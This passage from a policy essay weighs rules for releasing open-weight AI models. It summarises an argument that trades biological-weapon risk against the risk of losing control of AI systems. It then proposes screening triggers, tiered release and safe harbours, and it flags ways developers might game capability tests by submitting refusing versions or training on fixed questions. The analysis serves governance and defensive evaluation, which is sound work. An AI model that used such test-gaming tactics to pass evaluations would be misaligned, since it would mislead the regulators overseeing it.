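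Some rules also require things that open developers can't do. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that many proposals assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern its later use. In California, open-source developers persuaded legislators to change several such provisions without abandoning the safety goals. Slater adds that this required technical and legal expertise, which volunteer projects may not have.

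A requirement that keeps weights private also delays research. Tse and colleagues note that some studies of how models work need direct access to the weights, and that red teams can imitate attackers more realistically when they have the same files and tools as the attackers. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Hall, says companies give special access to some people who study defensive security, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Working defenders can face similar limits, as Hugging Face did when under attack.

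Restrictions can also concentrate power. If only a few companies can afford the tests, or if the law allows the strongest capabilities only in closed models, a few companies decide who can use advanced AI and on what terms. The economic value of open weights is hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* relies on related evidence, including an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent of national income worldwide in the long run, but AI models account for an unknown share of that.

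In the summer of 2026, more than 250 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter asking governments to use targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions on open weights. An August article in Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that open models should not therefore be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible if the law requires a test but rarely blocks a release.

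### The argument that open releases reduce larger risks

Some people who expect open-weight models to cause many deaths still oppose blocking their release. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that releasing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had this ability.

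The estimate is based on a rise of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. Those numbers alone give a little over 30,000 deaths a year. The rest of the estimate presumably comes from the chance of much worse pandemics or of early attacks that inspire others. Greenblatt values the damage at between 100 billion and 1 trillion dollars a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large.

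The risk that people will lose control of far more capable AI systems changes the balance for Greenblatt, who puts it at roughly 30 per cent. Open weights help outside researchers study how to prevent that loss of control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths, but considers them too uncertain to justify campaigning for such releases.

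The conclusion depends on effects too small to measure. A toll of 100,000 deaths is about one in 80,000 of the world's population, so a year of open releases would save more lives in expectation than were lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 80,000. If it raised that chance by the same amount, for instance by helping outsiders build more powerful systems, it would add expected deaths to that toll. Greenblatt acknowledges that open releases could raise the risk in this way but believes the benefits are larger.

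Greenblatt argues against blocking releases at this level of capability, but also calls it unacceptable for companies not to evaluate their models effectively for this risk. Greenblatt expects open releases to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, copy and sustain themselves without human help, or speed up the development of new biological weapons. The argument dates from June 2025, so anyone who applies it to a later model needs to test whether that model can do any of these things.

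### Designs for a requirement

A law can save most of the cost of testing by reserving full tests for unusual models. Suppose developers publish 40 open-weight models a year, of which 36 are ordinary, three are leading models and one is the first to pass a dangerous threshold. Testing each model prevents as much harm as in the earlier estimates, and each unit of harm prevented is worth $1 million. A full test costs $500,000 and a quick screening test costs $20,000. The screening test misses, on average, one in four of the unusual models and wrongly flags four ordinary ones.

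| Rule | Harm prevented | Cost of tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every model | $23.0 million | $20.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Screening for every model, full test for the seven flagged | $16.4 million | $4.3 million | $12.1 million |
| Full test for the four exceptional models, if regulators could identify them in advance | $21.6 million | $2.0 million | $19.6 million |

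The inputs are invented, but the results stay in the same order as long as exceptional models account for most of the preventable harm and full tests are expensive. Including the harm from delays would strengthen the case for screening, because it avoids a long delay for 32 of the 36 ordinary models.

#### Testing after a jump in capability

A law could require a full test only when screening shows that a model is well ahead of what attackers already have. Xinhua describes a possible later review that would work roughly this way. Tse and colleagues similarly limit their framework to open-weight models near the frontier.

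The trigger needs two conditions, because many small increases can add up without any single large one. For example, the law could require a full test if a model scores more than 5 points above the best existing open model, or more than 15 points above a fixed reference. In the earlier series of ten releases that each gained 3 points, no release would meet the first condition, but the second would apply from the sixth release. The sixth developer would have to test its model, not withhold it, so it would lose little by being sixth. If the test found the risk acceptable, the regulator could raise the reference to the new level.

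Developers could try to stay below the trigger by submitting a version that refuses questions or has poor tools. An independent tester should therefore run the screening after removing refusals. Developers could also train their models for a fixed set of questions, so some questions would have to stay private and change regularly.

#### Tiered release

Under a tiered system, the test result determines how widely the developer can share the model. An ordinary model could go straight to open weights, while a more dangerous one would first be offered only through a monitored service for a time. A law that set up this system could also give the regulator a deadline, like the 30 days in the June executive order, so that an inconclusive result didn't hold back a model indefinitely.

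The Transformer article suggests that in future some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, as with restricted medical databases. But a single leaked copy could make the weights public. If 200 organisations each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent. Letting approved researchers work on computers that the developer controls would be safer, though less convenient for them.

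#### Monitoring after release

Public institutes could track how quickly uncensored versions appear, what they cost to run and which crimes involve them. This tracking delays nobody and would provide the evidence most needed to estimate h and t. Incident reporting by developers, which the state laws rely on, is a poor substitute because developers can't see what people do with private copies. Monitoring can't undo a release, so for dangers like an epidemic it can complement testing before release but not replace it.

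#### Blocking and safe harbours

A power to block releases needs a higher standard of evidence than a power to require tests. *Responsibility follows control* would allow blocking only with extraordinary evidence, and only where safeguards in products and rules on their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. It accepts that the strongest argument for blocking is that nobody can reverse an open release. Regulators may seldom have such evidence for biology, because attacks are too rare to provide useful statistics and test scores are a poor guide to how much a model would help in practice. A temporary hold while testers confirm a worrying result would require less proof than a ban and would do less harm if the result turned out to be wrong.

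A law can also reward testing. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour generally protects anyone who meets set conditions from certain legal claims. If one condition were a worst-case fine-tuning test with published results, developers would have a reason to run the test without any threat to block their models. Foreign developers that wanted American customers might take part too. The incentive would be weak if developers faced little liability without the safe harbour.
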